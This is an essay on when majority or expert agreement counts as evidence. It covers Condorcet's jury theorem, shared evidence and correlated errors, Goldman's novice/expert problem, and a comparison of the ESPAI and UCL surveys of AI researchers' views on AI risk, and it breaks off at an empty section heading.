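# When majority belief is evidence: Condorcet's jury theorem, trust in experts, and AI researchers' views on AI risk

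## Condorcet's jury theorem: when a majority is likely to be right

People get most of their beliefs from other people, and on many questions the easiest evidence to find is how many people hold each view. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published a theorem about juries that is the oldest mathematical treatment of how strong this evidence is. Later writers have extended it to any group whose members answer a question with a correct answer, such as voters, panels of doctors, economic advisers, or AI researchers judging how dangerous AI will be.

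A person's credence in a claim is their degree of confidence in it, expressed as a probability. Learning that most people accept a claim should raise that credence only if people would be less likely to accept it were it false. The likelihood ratio measures this difference by dividing the probability of the evidence if the claim is true by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. Someone with a credence of 0.2 has odds of 1 to 4. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8 moves those odds to 8 to 4, a credence of about 0.67, while evidence with a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. If most people in a town say that the bridge is closed, the ratio is large, because few would say so if it were open. If most of them say that theirs is the friendliest town in the region, the ratio is close to 1, because people in the other towns say the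 same of theirs.

### The theorem

Condorcet considered a group that decides by majority vote between two possible answers to a question, one of them correct. A person's competence is the probability that their judgement on the question is correct. The theorem assumes that everyone has the same competence, that it exceeds one half, and that the judgements are independent, meaning that whether one person is right does not change the probability that another is right. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is correct rises as the group grows (through odd sizes, to avoid ties) and tends to 1.

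*Jury Theorems* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) proves the theorem by treating the judgements as tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. By the law of large numbers, the share of correct answers approaches the competence *p* as the group grows. Since *p* is above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1. A separate argument shows that the majority also becomes more reliable each time two voters are added. The two new voters can change the result only if the majority led by one vote and they both vote against it. Either they are both wrong and overturn a correct majority, or they are both right and overturn an incorrect one. The second case is more probable than the first by a factor of *p*/(1−*p*), which is greater than 1 whenever *p* is above one half.

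The majority's reliability rises quickly with group size. At a competence of 0.6, a majority of 11 people is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. Even a competence of 0.51 is enough if the group is large. *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2012) puts the reliability of a majority of 100,000 such voters at about 0.99999999987. When competence is below one half, however, larger groups are less reliable. At a competence of 0.4, a majority of 101 is right only about 2% of the time, far less often than any one of its members.

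Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that a group whose members consistently judge worse than a coin flip is unlikely to stay that way, because anyone who becomes aware of the problem can do better by reversing every judgement. This is a fair point about questions with quick feedback. It has much less force when the answers arrive decades later or each question is the first of its kind, because people then have no record showing that they are usually wrong.

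The premise of equal competence matters too. If each new member of the group is less competent than the last, and competence falls quickly enough towards one half, the majority can become less reliable as the group grows and end up no better than a coin toss. If average competence stays above one half by some fixed margin, the probability that the majority is right still approaches 1, but it may not rise steadily.

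### What a margin of votes is worth

Condorcet's theorem gives the probability of a correct majority before anyone has voted. A person who has seen the votes wants something else, the probability that the majority is correct given how the vote went. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, works this out with Bayes's theorem. Suppose that everyone has competence *p* whichever answer is true, and that once the true answer is given the votes are independent. A vote for the claim then multiplies the odds on it by *p*/(1−*p*), and a vote against divides them by the same amount. Opposing votes cancel in pairs, and the likelihood ratio of the whole vote is

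(*p*/(1−*p*))^(votes for − votes against).

Only the margin between the two sides matters, not the size of the group or the percentage in favour. A vote of 55 to 45 counts as much as a vote of 10 to 0. At a competence of 0.6, each multiplies the odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. In List's example, 507 votes against 493 are stronger evidence than 12 against none, because the margin is 14 rather than 12.

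The resulting credence depends on the prior. Evidence that favors a claim by 58 to 1 raises a credence of 0.5 to 0.98, but raises a credence of 0.01 only to about 0.37. List calculates that if a defendant's prior probability of guilt is 0.001, jurors of competence 0.6 need a margin of 29 votes to raise it to 0.99. A unanimous vote of 29 jurors would be enough, and so would a vote of 315 to 285.

The formula extends to voters of unequal competence by giving each vote its own factor. One person of competence 0.9 multiplies the odds by 9, while five people of competence 0.6 who all agree multiply them by about 7.6. If the five disagree with the more competent person, that person's opinion should prevail. Simple majority voting is therefore a poor way to pool opinions when competence varies a lot and somebody knows who the more competent people are.

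There are two good reasons to doubt that votes of 55–45 and 10–0 are equally strong evidence. List gives one, which is that competence may depend on which answer is true. Suppose jurors recognise guilt with probability 0.8 but innocence with probability only 0.6. About 80 in 100 should then vote to convict a guilty defendant, and about 40 in 100 an innocent one. A 55–45 vote for guilt is therefore much more likely if the defendant is innocent, and it divides the odds of guilt by roughly 82,000, while a 10–0 vote still multiplies them by about 1,000. Competence often differs in this way when one answer is much more specific than the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a panel of climate experts who may easily recognise that temperatures will rise but are unlikely to endorse a rise of exactly 2.3 degrees, even if that is the truth.

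The other reason is that nobody knows the voters' competence beforehand, and the vote itself is evidence about it. Romeijn and Atkinson (2009), in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, start by treating every competence between one half and 1 as equally probable, then update on the result. A unanimous vote of 10 gives the majority's answer a probability of 0.9995. A vote of 56 to 44 gives it only 0.884, despite the larger margin, because a close result in a large group is a sign that the question is hard. As the group grows without limit, the probability falls to one half if the margin stays fixed, but goes to 1 if the percentage in favour stays fixed. This seems the better model for most real cases, but it still assumes that people judge independently, and Romeijn and Atkinson concede that unanimity in a small jury may be groupthink.

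### Why people err together

Having jurors vote in secret from separate rooms prevents them from influencing one another, but it does not make their errors independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine a government that asks a panel of economists, late in 2007, whether a recession is coming, and forbids them to communicate. The economists all consult the same public figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and interpret them with the same theories. If one economist turns out to be wrong, the figures are more likely to be misleading, so the next economist is more likely to be wrong too. Anything that shapes several people's judgements at once is a common cause. Common causes include shared evidence, training and methods, and even weather that gives the whole panel a headache.

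Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025), in *The problem of dependency*, give the example of two doctors who reach the same diagnosis. They may have read the same test results, trained at the same place, or spoken to each other beforehand. Each case calls for a different correction, but an observer who sees only that the doctors agree cannot tell which applies. In the experiments that Pilditch and colleagues review, lay people failed to see how redundant two sources are when both rely on the same evidence, though they judged the effect of a shared background better. Independence is not always an advantage. Repeated positive results from one instrument raise confidence that it works, and if its reliability was in doubt, this can be worth more than a positive result from a second instrument.

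The usual solution is to hold the common causes fixed. Given the figures, the theories and the weather, the economists' remaining errors are independent of one another. This is called conditional independence. A version of Condorcet's theorem that assumes only conditional independence, the Conditional Jury Theorem, has the same two conclusions. However, it needs a stronger premise about competence, because people must be right more often than not whatever those fixed facts happen to be.

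Dietrich and Spiekermann find that the theorem's two premises, independence and competence, are each reasonable on some reading, but almost never on the same one. Independence is believable only if we hold fixed all the common causes of people's judgments, including their shared evidence. But some possible bodies of shared evidence are misleading, and people given misleading evidence are usually wrong. Competence is believable only if we average over good and bad evidence, and then people's errors are correlated.

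A majority can be right less often than a single member, even if votes are independent given the problem and each member is right more than half the time across problems. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a group that faces easy and difficult problems equally often. Each member is right with probability 0.99 on the easy ones and 0.49 on the difficult ones, and so is right 74% of the time overall. If the group is very large, its majority is right on nearly every easy problem and wrong on nearly every difficult one, so it is right only about half the time.

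Their replacement, the Competence-Sensitive Jury Theorem, has a weaker premise that excludes such cases. With the common causes held fixed, competence may fall below one half, but it must exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. For example, it must be 0.6 at least as often as 0.4, and 0.9 at least as often as 0.1. Larger groups are then still more reliable than smaller ones, but instead of approaching 1, their reliability approaches the probability that the circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither answer. If economists face easy problems 80% of the time and difficult ones 20% of the time, a majority of them will be right at most 80% of the time, however many there are.

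Condorcet's optimism may be nearly justified when every new member of the group runs a fresh experiment, because each member then adds new evidence and not just another reading of the old evidence. Even then, a flaw common to all the experiments, such as a chemical in the sample that spoils every test, again limits how reliable the majority can become, however large the group.

### A worked example

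Suppose that a group's shared evidence on a yes-or-no question is sound with probability 0.8 and misleading with probability 0.2, whichever answer is true. Each person is right with probability 0.7 when the evidence is sound and 0.3 when it is misleading. Given whether the evidence is sound or misleading, people judge independently. Each person's overall probability of being right is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The table compares the reliability of a majority in this group with that of a majority in a group whose members are also right with probability 0.62 but judge fully independently.

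| Size of group | Fully independent | Shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | 68% | 67% |
| 11 | 80% | 75% |
| 101 | 99% | 80% |

The difference is slight for small groups, but by 101 people the group with shared evidence has reached its ceiling of 80%.

Suppose someone learns that 70% of a huge group accepts a claim. Either the claim is true and the evidence sound, or the claim is false and the evidence misleading. The probability of seeing 70% in favour is 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Someone who thought the claim as likely to be true as false should move to 0.8, and someone who gave it a probability of 0.1 should move to about 0.31.

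One randomly chosen member's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 0.62/0.38, or about 1.6, so the whole group provides slightly less evidence than three independent people would. Someone who overlooked the shared evidence and applied the vote-margin formula to a 700 to 300 vote would multiply the odds by a number with 86 digits.

A more lopsided majority is not necessarily better evidence. If sound evidence persuades 95% of people of the truth, and misleading evidence persuades 95% of them of the error, a 95% majority in a huge group still has a likelihood ratio of 4. The size of a consensus is informative only if misleading evidence tends to produce a different size of consensus from sound evidence. If misleading evidence left people more divided, say 60 to 40, a 95% majority in a huge group would be nearly conclusive. Interpreting the percentage therefore requires some idea of how united the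 group would be if it were wrong.

### Whether deliberation helps

Discussion before a vote gives people's opinions common causes, because they hear each other's arguments. This seems harmful under Condorcet's original premises, which require votes to be independent. The Competence-Sensitive theorem treats the discussion as one of the facts held fixed, so it does not threaten conditional independence, and what matters is whether it makes people more competent. It usually should, because it gives them more information, but it can also spread misleading evidence or start a cascade in which people follow a bad opinion leader.

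Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, model the process in more detail. Each person holds some pieces of evidence, adds up their weight for and against, and votes accordingly. In discussion, people share only some of their evidence and take in only some of what others share. A vote can fail to make full use of the group's evidence in several ways. A piece that many people hold affects many votes and so counts too heavily. Well-informed and ill-informed people have equal votes. And different people may hold two facts that matter only in combination.

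In the model, discussion reliably brings scattered facts together and reduces the harm from unequal information. It can make the overcounting worse, though, and in four situations it does so systematically enough to leave the majority less reliable than before:

- people start with no evidence in common, so that nothing was overcounted until they talked;
- people are very bad at passing evidence on but very good at taking it in;
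- some pieces are far easier to pass on than others;
- some pieces are far easier to take in than others.

A vivid anecdote that everyone repeats, set against a technical argument few can follow, would be an example of the last two. Dietrich and Spiekermann recommend discussion with wide participation in which no kind of evidence has a built-in advantage. These results come from mathematics and simulation, not from observing real groups, but they explain how a well-meant exchange of views can make a majority less likely to be right.

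### Averaging numerical estimates

When the answer to a question is a number, such as a date or a probability, the natural counterpart of a majority vote is the average or the median. The statistician Francis Galton reported in 1907 that the median guess in a competition to judge the weight of an ox was within 0.8% of the truth. The law of large numbers again explains why this can work. If the estimates are independent and right on average, errors above and below the truth cancel, and the mean converges on the true value as the group grows. The weak point is the condition that the estimates be right on average. If everyone guesses 50 kilograms too high because they all learned on heavier animals, the mean will be off by the same amount however many people guess.

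Correlation between errors gives a way to count the cost. Let each of *n* estimates have an error of variance σ², and let any two errors have correlation *r*. The variance of the average error is then σ²(1 + (*n*−1)*r*)/*n*. For *m* independent estimates it would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent estimates the correlated ones are worth:

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n*−1)*r*).

At *r* = 0.1, ten estimates are worth about 5 independent ones, a hundred are worth about 9, and a thousand about 10. However large the group, the equivalent number of independent estimates never exceeds 1/*r*. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) also concludes that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

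Correlated errors are dangerous because they can't be detected from the estimates alone. If individual guesses at the ox's weight are typically off by 50 kilograms, the average of a thousand independent guesses is typically off by about 1.6 kilograms. With a correlation of 0.1 between the errors, the average is typically off by about 16 kilograms. Yet the correlated guesses scatter around their own average almost as widely as the independent ones, because a shared error moves them all together. A margin of error calculated from the scatter of the correlated guesses would therefore be about ten times too small.

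Usually nobody knows the correlation. In *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023) study an agent who understands each source individually but not how the sources are related, and who wants the highest guaranteed payoff under the worst possible correlation. With two states of the world and two actions, this agent can do no better than to pick one source and ignore the rest. Few people need a guarantee that strict, and even a rough guess at the correlation is better than none. If *r* is between 0.05 and 0.3, a thousand estimates are worth between three and twenty independent ones.

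## How a non-expert can choose between experts who disagree

To use any of these formulas, a person must know how competent people are and how strongly their errors are correlated. Someone listening to two economists who contradict each other usually knows neither. Socrates raises this problem in Plato's *Charmides* when he asks whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. *Experts* (Goldman 2001) gave the question its modern form.

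Goldman's novice either has no opinions in the experts' field or does not trust their own opinions enough to judge the experts by them. A scientist assessing a colleague, by contrast, can compare the colleague's views with their own. The philosopher John Hardwig had argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman was less pessimistic, and compared the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman asks whether novices can check experts in similar ways.

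Goldman defines an expert as someone who has more true beliefs or fewer false ones about a field than the vast majority of people, and who can use this knowledge to answer new questions correctly. An expert must also have a substantial body of true beliefs, so doing slightly better than a badly misinformed public is not enough. Someone who knows all the evidence and every colleague's opinion but draws the wrong conclusions is an expert only in a weaker sense, which Goldman also allows. So when a novice faces two people with excellent reputations, it may be that only one of them is an expert in the full sense, or neither.

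Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the experts' field and the novice cannot tell whether it is true, and exoteric if the novice can check it. Most premises of an expert's argument are esoteric, and a novice also has difficulty judging how strongly they support the conclusion. Goldman lists five sources of evidence that a novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

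### What a novice can check

A novice who cannot judge an argument can sometimes judge how it fares in a debate. If one expert offers a rebuttal to every piece of the other's evidence, and the other offers none, the first probably knows more and so is more likely to be right. But this sign is easy to fake. Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects a well-prepared debater to outshine a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also good at debating.

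Credentials are a form of agreement among experts. A university gives a doctorate to people who have mastered the methods and accept the facts that its examiners consider fundamental. The degree is good evidence of expertise only if the examiners are experts themselves. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who cast serious doubt on the expertise of mental health professionals despite their many credentials. Credentials can distinguish a climate scientist from someone with no training, but long disputes usually have well-qualified people on both sides. Levy's example is Frederick Seitz, a president of the US National Academy of Sciences who later allied himself with people spreading doubt about climate change.

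Conflicts of interest are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues compared economic analyses of new cancer drugs. They found that 38% of nonprofit-funded analyses reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of company-funded ones. Part of the gap may exist because companies fund analyses of drugs they already expect to do well. Either way, a reader learns little about a drug when a company-funded analysis reaches no unfavourable conclusion, because that is true of 95% of them.

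Comparing two experts' interests doesn't help if their whole field shares a bias. Goldman mentions fields that miss relevant evidence because they exclude certain viewpoints, and fields that exaggerate their findings to attract funding. A shared bias could also arise wherever most people who study a technology make their living building it. A novice who consults more members of such a field, or the bodies that certify them, will encounter the same bias.

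Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can check some of an expert's past answers because a statement that only experts can judge at one time may be one that anyone can judge later. He gives the example of a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether this was true, but on the day anyone in Santa Fe can look up and see. Someone whose predictions repeatedly come true must have knowledge or methods that other people lack, and a novice can see this without learning the methods. The same goes for a doctor who keeps choosing, from thousands of medicines, one that works. Once a few experts have proved themselves, a novice also has some reason to trust the people they train and recommend.

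Many disputes are about things that nobody can check soon, such as what AI will do by 2060. Even a visible success may be evidence of a narrower skill than it seems. Levy points out that if new brake pads work, this shows that the mechanic knew how to fit them, but not that the car needed them. Sometimes researchers also disagree about what happened, as they still do about the 2008 recession's effect on death rates.

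Levy concludes that Goldman's criteria fail novices who are really at a loss. To judge whether one expert's conflicts of interest are worse than another's, or whether a past success is relevant, novices would need the expertise they lack. In his view, people use the criteria only to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, and people on the wrong side of a dispute do this too. His argument is convincing for disputes like the one over climate change, in which one side has deliberately made the evidence hard to read. But these disputes are a biased sample because, as Levy himself notes, disputes tend not to last when track records are easy to read. The criteria could therefore work well most of the time and yet fail in nearly every dispute that is still going on.

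### Counting experts

The remaining source of evidence is agreement, which a novice can measure by counting the experts on each side. Goldman gives two cases in which counting goes wrong. In the first, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even a thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, although each is exactly as reliable as the guru. In the second, four people uncritically repeat the same rumour, and hearing it from all four is no better evidence than hearing it from one.

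Goldman explains both cases with likelihood ratios. Let H be the claim, X the fact that the first expert believes it, and Y the fact that the second does. The likelihood ratio of the first expert's belief is P(X | H) / P(X | not-H), where the bar means "given". The ratio for both beliefs together is

[P(X | H) / P(X | not-H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H)].

The second factor measures what the second expert adds. It is the probability that the second expert agrees with the first when the first is right, divided by the probability of agreement when the first is wrong. For a blind follower both probabilities are 1, so the factor is 1 and the follower adds nothing. Goldman calls anyone whose two probabilities are equal a non-discriminating reflector. Someone who agrees 40% of the time, whether the first expert is right or wrong, also adds nothing.

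The table shows what various second experts add when the first expert's belief has a likelihood ratio of 4 and the novice starts with a credence of 0.2.

| Second expert | Agrees if the claim is true | Agrees if it is false | Combined ratio | Novice's credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 4 | 0.5 |
| Non-discriminating reflector | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Partly independent | 0.9 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.6 |
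| Conditionally independent equal | 0.8 | 0.2 | 16 | 0.8 |

A second expert's agreement counts as further evidence only if the novice has some reason to think that the second expert might have noticed if the first was wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second expert may have reached the belief independently, such as through a different experiment, or may have checked the first expert's reasons for flaws the first had not considered and found them sound.

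Goldman accepts that if experts are partly independent and each is more reliable than chance, greater numbers are better evidence, and a novice may well be justified in following a nearly unanimous field. When opinion is more evenly divided, a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. For example, a leader with a ratio of 4 and ten non-discriminating followers have a combined ratio of only 4. Two independent experts on the other side, each as reliable as the leader, have a combined ratio of 16, so the two outweigh the eleven by 4 to 1.

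Goldman applies this to creationism. Even if scientific creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not expect a novice to give the creationists' views more credence, because he thinks creationists depend more on their opinion leaders than evolutionary scientists do. But he assumes that the novice knows roughly what philosophers know about how the two groups form their beliefs, and a novice who knew only the headcounts could not reach the same conclusion.

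The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices who know nothing about whether experts' opinions are independent should presume that they are. His general principle is that we may treat a factor as irrelevant to a probability until we have a reason to think otherwise. A novice could then count the experts on each side. Goldman replied that novices do have such a reason, because two people in the same field have very often learned from the same person or group, even if they have never influenced each other. A novice can know this without knowing much about the field. Goldman's reply seems right, and overlooking shared influences can make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

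Shared evidence matters just as much when experts report credences. Weatherson (2021), in *Mixing Expert Opinion*, imagines an urn of 25 black and 25 white marbles, one of which has an invisible mark. An expert sees a jar containing the marked marble and nine random others, and reports the share of white marbles as a credence that the marked one is white. Suppose two experts both report 0.7. If they saw the same jar, the novice should also settle on 0.7. If the second expert saw the marked marble with nine newly drawn ones, the novice has two separate pieces of evidence and should go above both experts, to about 0.84. When the experts share only some of their evidence, Weatherson suggests approximating the answer with a weighted average of these two results. If they share about half, that gives about 0.77.

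### When followers choose whom to follow

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's formal argument depends on an "illegitimate assumption". According to Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Goldman assumes that a novice's credence in a claim stays the same on learning that a non-discriminating reflector, someone who would believe whatever the leader said, agrees with it. Coady replies that a follower's agreement can be new evidence about the leader. People who repeat a meteorologist's forecast may be bad at meteorology but good at judging meteorologists, a skill Coady calls meta-expertise. Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's book *What to Believe Now* with the same title, finds the argument persuasive. Even if most climate scientists had simply accepted a few colleagues' conclusions, their choice of whom to believe would be evidence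 that those colleagues were right.

A calculation shows how much evidence such followers can add. Suppose a forecaster is equally likely to be good, and right 90% of the time, or poor, and right half the time. A prediction of rain from this forecaster has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Now suppose a follower repeats a good forecaster's predictions with probability 0.9 and a poor forecaster's with probability 0.3, without looking at the sky. If the follower repeats the prediction, the forecaster is more likely to be good, and the ratio rises to 4. If more followers of this kind repeated it, the ratio would rise further, but never above 9, the ratio for a forecaster whom the novice knows to be good.

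Coady is therefore right that people who defer completely can add evidence, but this does not refute Goldman's formula. A correct prediction is more likely to come from a good forecaster, so the follower repeats correct predictions more often (69% of the time) than incorrect ones (40%). This follower is not a non-discriminating reflector by Goldman's definition, and Goldman's formula gives the correct ratio of 4. It is a mistake to assume that everyone who defers is a non-discriminating reflector. Still, followers who only vouch for a leader cannot catch the errors that even a good leader makes, so additional followers soon add little evidence.

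Coady takes a similar view of rumours. People tend to repeat stories they find plausible, so he thinks a rumour usually becomes more credible as it spreads. Alexandra objects that people often find a story plausible because it fits their other false beliefs. For example, anti-Semitic populations in medieval Europe spread the blood libel, the false story that Jews murdered Christian children for their rituals. Workplace rumours, however, tend to be accurate and to become more so over time. Alexandra thinks this is because employees have a stake in the truth, several of them usually know something relevant, and they learn which colleagues are unreliable.

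In 2013 the philosopher Jennifer Lackey attacked the independence requirement. She distinguished between relying on someone else's word autonomously and merely parroting it. A person who relies on it autonomously considers whether the source is reliable, watches for contrary evidence, and compares the claim with what they already believe. Alves and Posselt give the example of a food analyst who was absent when a colleague tested a pizza for gluten, but who accepts the result because she knows and trusts the colleague. Lackey argues that this kind of agreement adds support even if the belief depends completely on the colleague's word. A person who merely parrots the colleague adds no support, but Lackey's explanation is that such a person isn't forming beliefs rationally and so isn't the equal of the other experts. On her view, both cases can be explained without a rule that dependent opinions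 don't count.

### Agreement that anyone could have predicted

In *Belief Dependence* (2019), Barnett answers Lackey with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies. People can tell a chicken's sex from its head movements or from its strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. Dawn judges from a chicken's head movements that it is female, while millions of people judge from its strut that it is male. A bystander who knows all this should consider the two answers equally likely, because everyone who goes by the strut is certain to get the same result. The millions are as rational as Dawn and need not have had any contact with one another, so Lackey's distinction cannot explain why their opinions count as one, and some independence requirement is needed after all.

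On Barnett's own account, a second opinion adds nothing if a novice who knew the first could have predicted the second with certainty. This also explains what is right in Lackey's argument. Suppose that Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam only if he thinks she is reliable. If we don't know what he thinks of her, his copying is evidence that he thinks she is reliable, which supports her answer. If we already know that he thinks she is reliable, we have that support whether or not he takes the exam, so his copying adds nothing.

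Barnett adds that if two people have complementary skills, and so rarely make the same mistake, their agreement can be even stronger evidence than agreement between two equally reliable people who are independent.

Another of Barnett's cases shows that unpredictability is not enough to make an opinion count. Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he gives the opposite answer. His answer is therefore unpredictable, but it adds no evidence for anyone who knows hers, because the die has nothing to do with the logic problem. Barnett accepts this and treats Chad's opinion as a mixture of Beth's opinion and random noise. Goldman's formula gives the result more directly. Chad agrees with probability 5/6 whether Beth is right or wrong, so he is a non-discriminating reflector. A second expert's agreement counts only if disagreement would have been more likely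 had the first expert been wrong.

### Autonomy and different perspectives

Experts on a committee may go along with their colleagues because a unanimous report has more influence. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, asks why it is better for them to decide autonomously, which means that nobody accepts a claim merely because another expert does. In 2020, the philosopher Finnur Dellsén offered a proof that agreement among more autonomous experts is more reliable. He assumed that a more autonomous group and a less autonomous one are equally likely to agree on a claim if it is true. But the less autonomous group agrees more often overall, so all its extra agreement must then be on false claims. Wright shows that the result reverses if we instead assume that both groups are equally likely to agree on a false claim. Probability theory alone gives no reason to prefer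 either assumption.

Wright argues instead that, other things being equal, a group that examines a claim from a wider range of critical viewpoints is less likely to accept it in error. Wright calls this critical triangulation. If Iris accepts a claim on Jill's word, the group loses any objection that only Iris could have raised. Jill may still persuade Iris with an argument, as long as Iris thinks it through for herself. Such autonomy helps little unless the experts differ in knowledge and skill, since ten identical experts would only check the same evidence ten times. On a question about unemployment, Wright would therefore prefer a panel of a central-bank economist, an experimental economist and a sociologist to three economists from the same central bank.

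This is plausible, but Wright does not test it on real groups, and it supports a weaker conclusion than Dellsén's. Autonomy may make experts agree less often on true claims as well as false ones. Suppose a deferential group would agree on a claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 2. If more autonomy lowers these probabilities to 0.6 and 0.1, the ratio rises to 6, but if it lowers them to 0.4 and 0.2, the ratio is still 2. Wright expects something closer to the first result, because objections from genuine experts should stop more false claims than true ones.

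A novice also has to find out how far the experts judged the evidence for themselves. Critics of a scientific consensus often dismiss it as groupthink, and Levy argues that outsiders cannot tell whether the critics are right. Some deference is normal in science. Biologists rely on evolutionary theory without being experts in it, co-authors often cannot replicate each other's work, and the right amount of deference varies from field to field. An outsider can still find out whether separate teams collected separate data and whether people who now accept a claim first tried to refute it. If there is no sign of either, a novice should give most of the weight to the few experts who did the original work, and only a little to how many others believe them.

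## What surveys of AI researchers say about AI risk

The best-known survey of AI researchers' views on AI risk is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research organisation AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues, including NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. About 15% responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of these 2,778 people. It came out in a journal in October 2025, two years after the survey. The 2024 results do not seem to have been published, and papers written in 2026 still quote the 2023 figures.

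Respondents were asked to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (such as human extinction). The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. Overall, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

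Each respondent also answered one of three questions about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances, at any time | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |

These answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more probable than extinction from AI by any route. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the numbers are clearly rough. It is also unclear which outcomes respondents had in mind. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey, Katja Grace, who leads it, accepts that respondents may have put only a small part of their probability on literal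 extinction and the rest on disempowerment or other disasters.

### Two surveys that seem to disagree

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a University College London (UCL) survey that seemed to find much less concern. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, the team asked researchers who had written AI preprints "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written replies into categories. Only 3.4% of replies named existential risk, and 4.0% named alignment and control, meaning the problem of keeping AI in line with human values and under human control. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of the respondents saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% saw about as many of each, and 9% saw more risks. *Are AI researchers concerned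 about the existential threat of AI?*, by team member Karanam, concludes that most researchers are not preoccupied with extinction.

Both results can be true. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. We can infer little about a person's other worries from their greatest one, so the 1.3% of UCL replies that named the environment don't show how many AI researchers care about AI's carbon emissions. The two groups seem to rank the dangers similarly. When AI Impacts asked about eleven worrying scenarios, the spread of false information came top, and 86% of respondents said it deserved substantial or extreme concern. More than 30% said the same of each of the others, including a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals.

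The 3% figure also depends on how the UCL team drew its categories. The team separated existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and disempowerment. Together these five categories come to 12%, more than malicious use, although some replies may have been counted in two or three of them. Combining categories also raises the figures for other worries, and nearly 25% of replies mentioned some kind of misuse, overuse or uncritical use. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, says that it involved subjective judgement and that 3% "doesn't tell the full story".

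Each team has criticised the other's approach. O'Donovan and colleagues object that ESPAI treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how varied and uncertain their views are. They also note that AI Impacts, which runs the survey, focuses on existential risk. AI Impacts replies that every policy decision relies on some guess about the future, and that even rough guesses disprove the old claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. This is a good defence of asking the question, but it doesn't show that the answers are accurate, and AI Impacts doesn't claim that it does.

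Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, made a related objection in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He declined to take part after reading the questions, which he thought were framed from the viewpoint of people who already worry about existential risk. Some questions did require respondents to assume the arrival of machines that outperform people at everything, but the three extinction questions did not, and their medians were just as high. Half of the respondents also answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction.

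AI Impacts' main complaint about the UCL survey is that too few people answered it. The UCL team gives a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey, 7,595 of the 99,516 people invited. Only 5,318 finished, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. AI Impacts also complained that it was unclear how the team chose whom to invite. The team explains in its 2026 paper that it drew names at random from 165,226 preprint authors in four AI-related subject areas. It accepts that some self-selection is likely, but does not estimate how the people who ignored the invitation might have differed from those who responded.

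### Who did not answer

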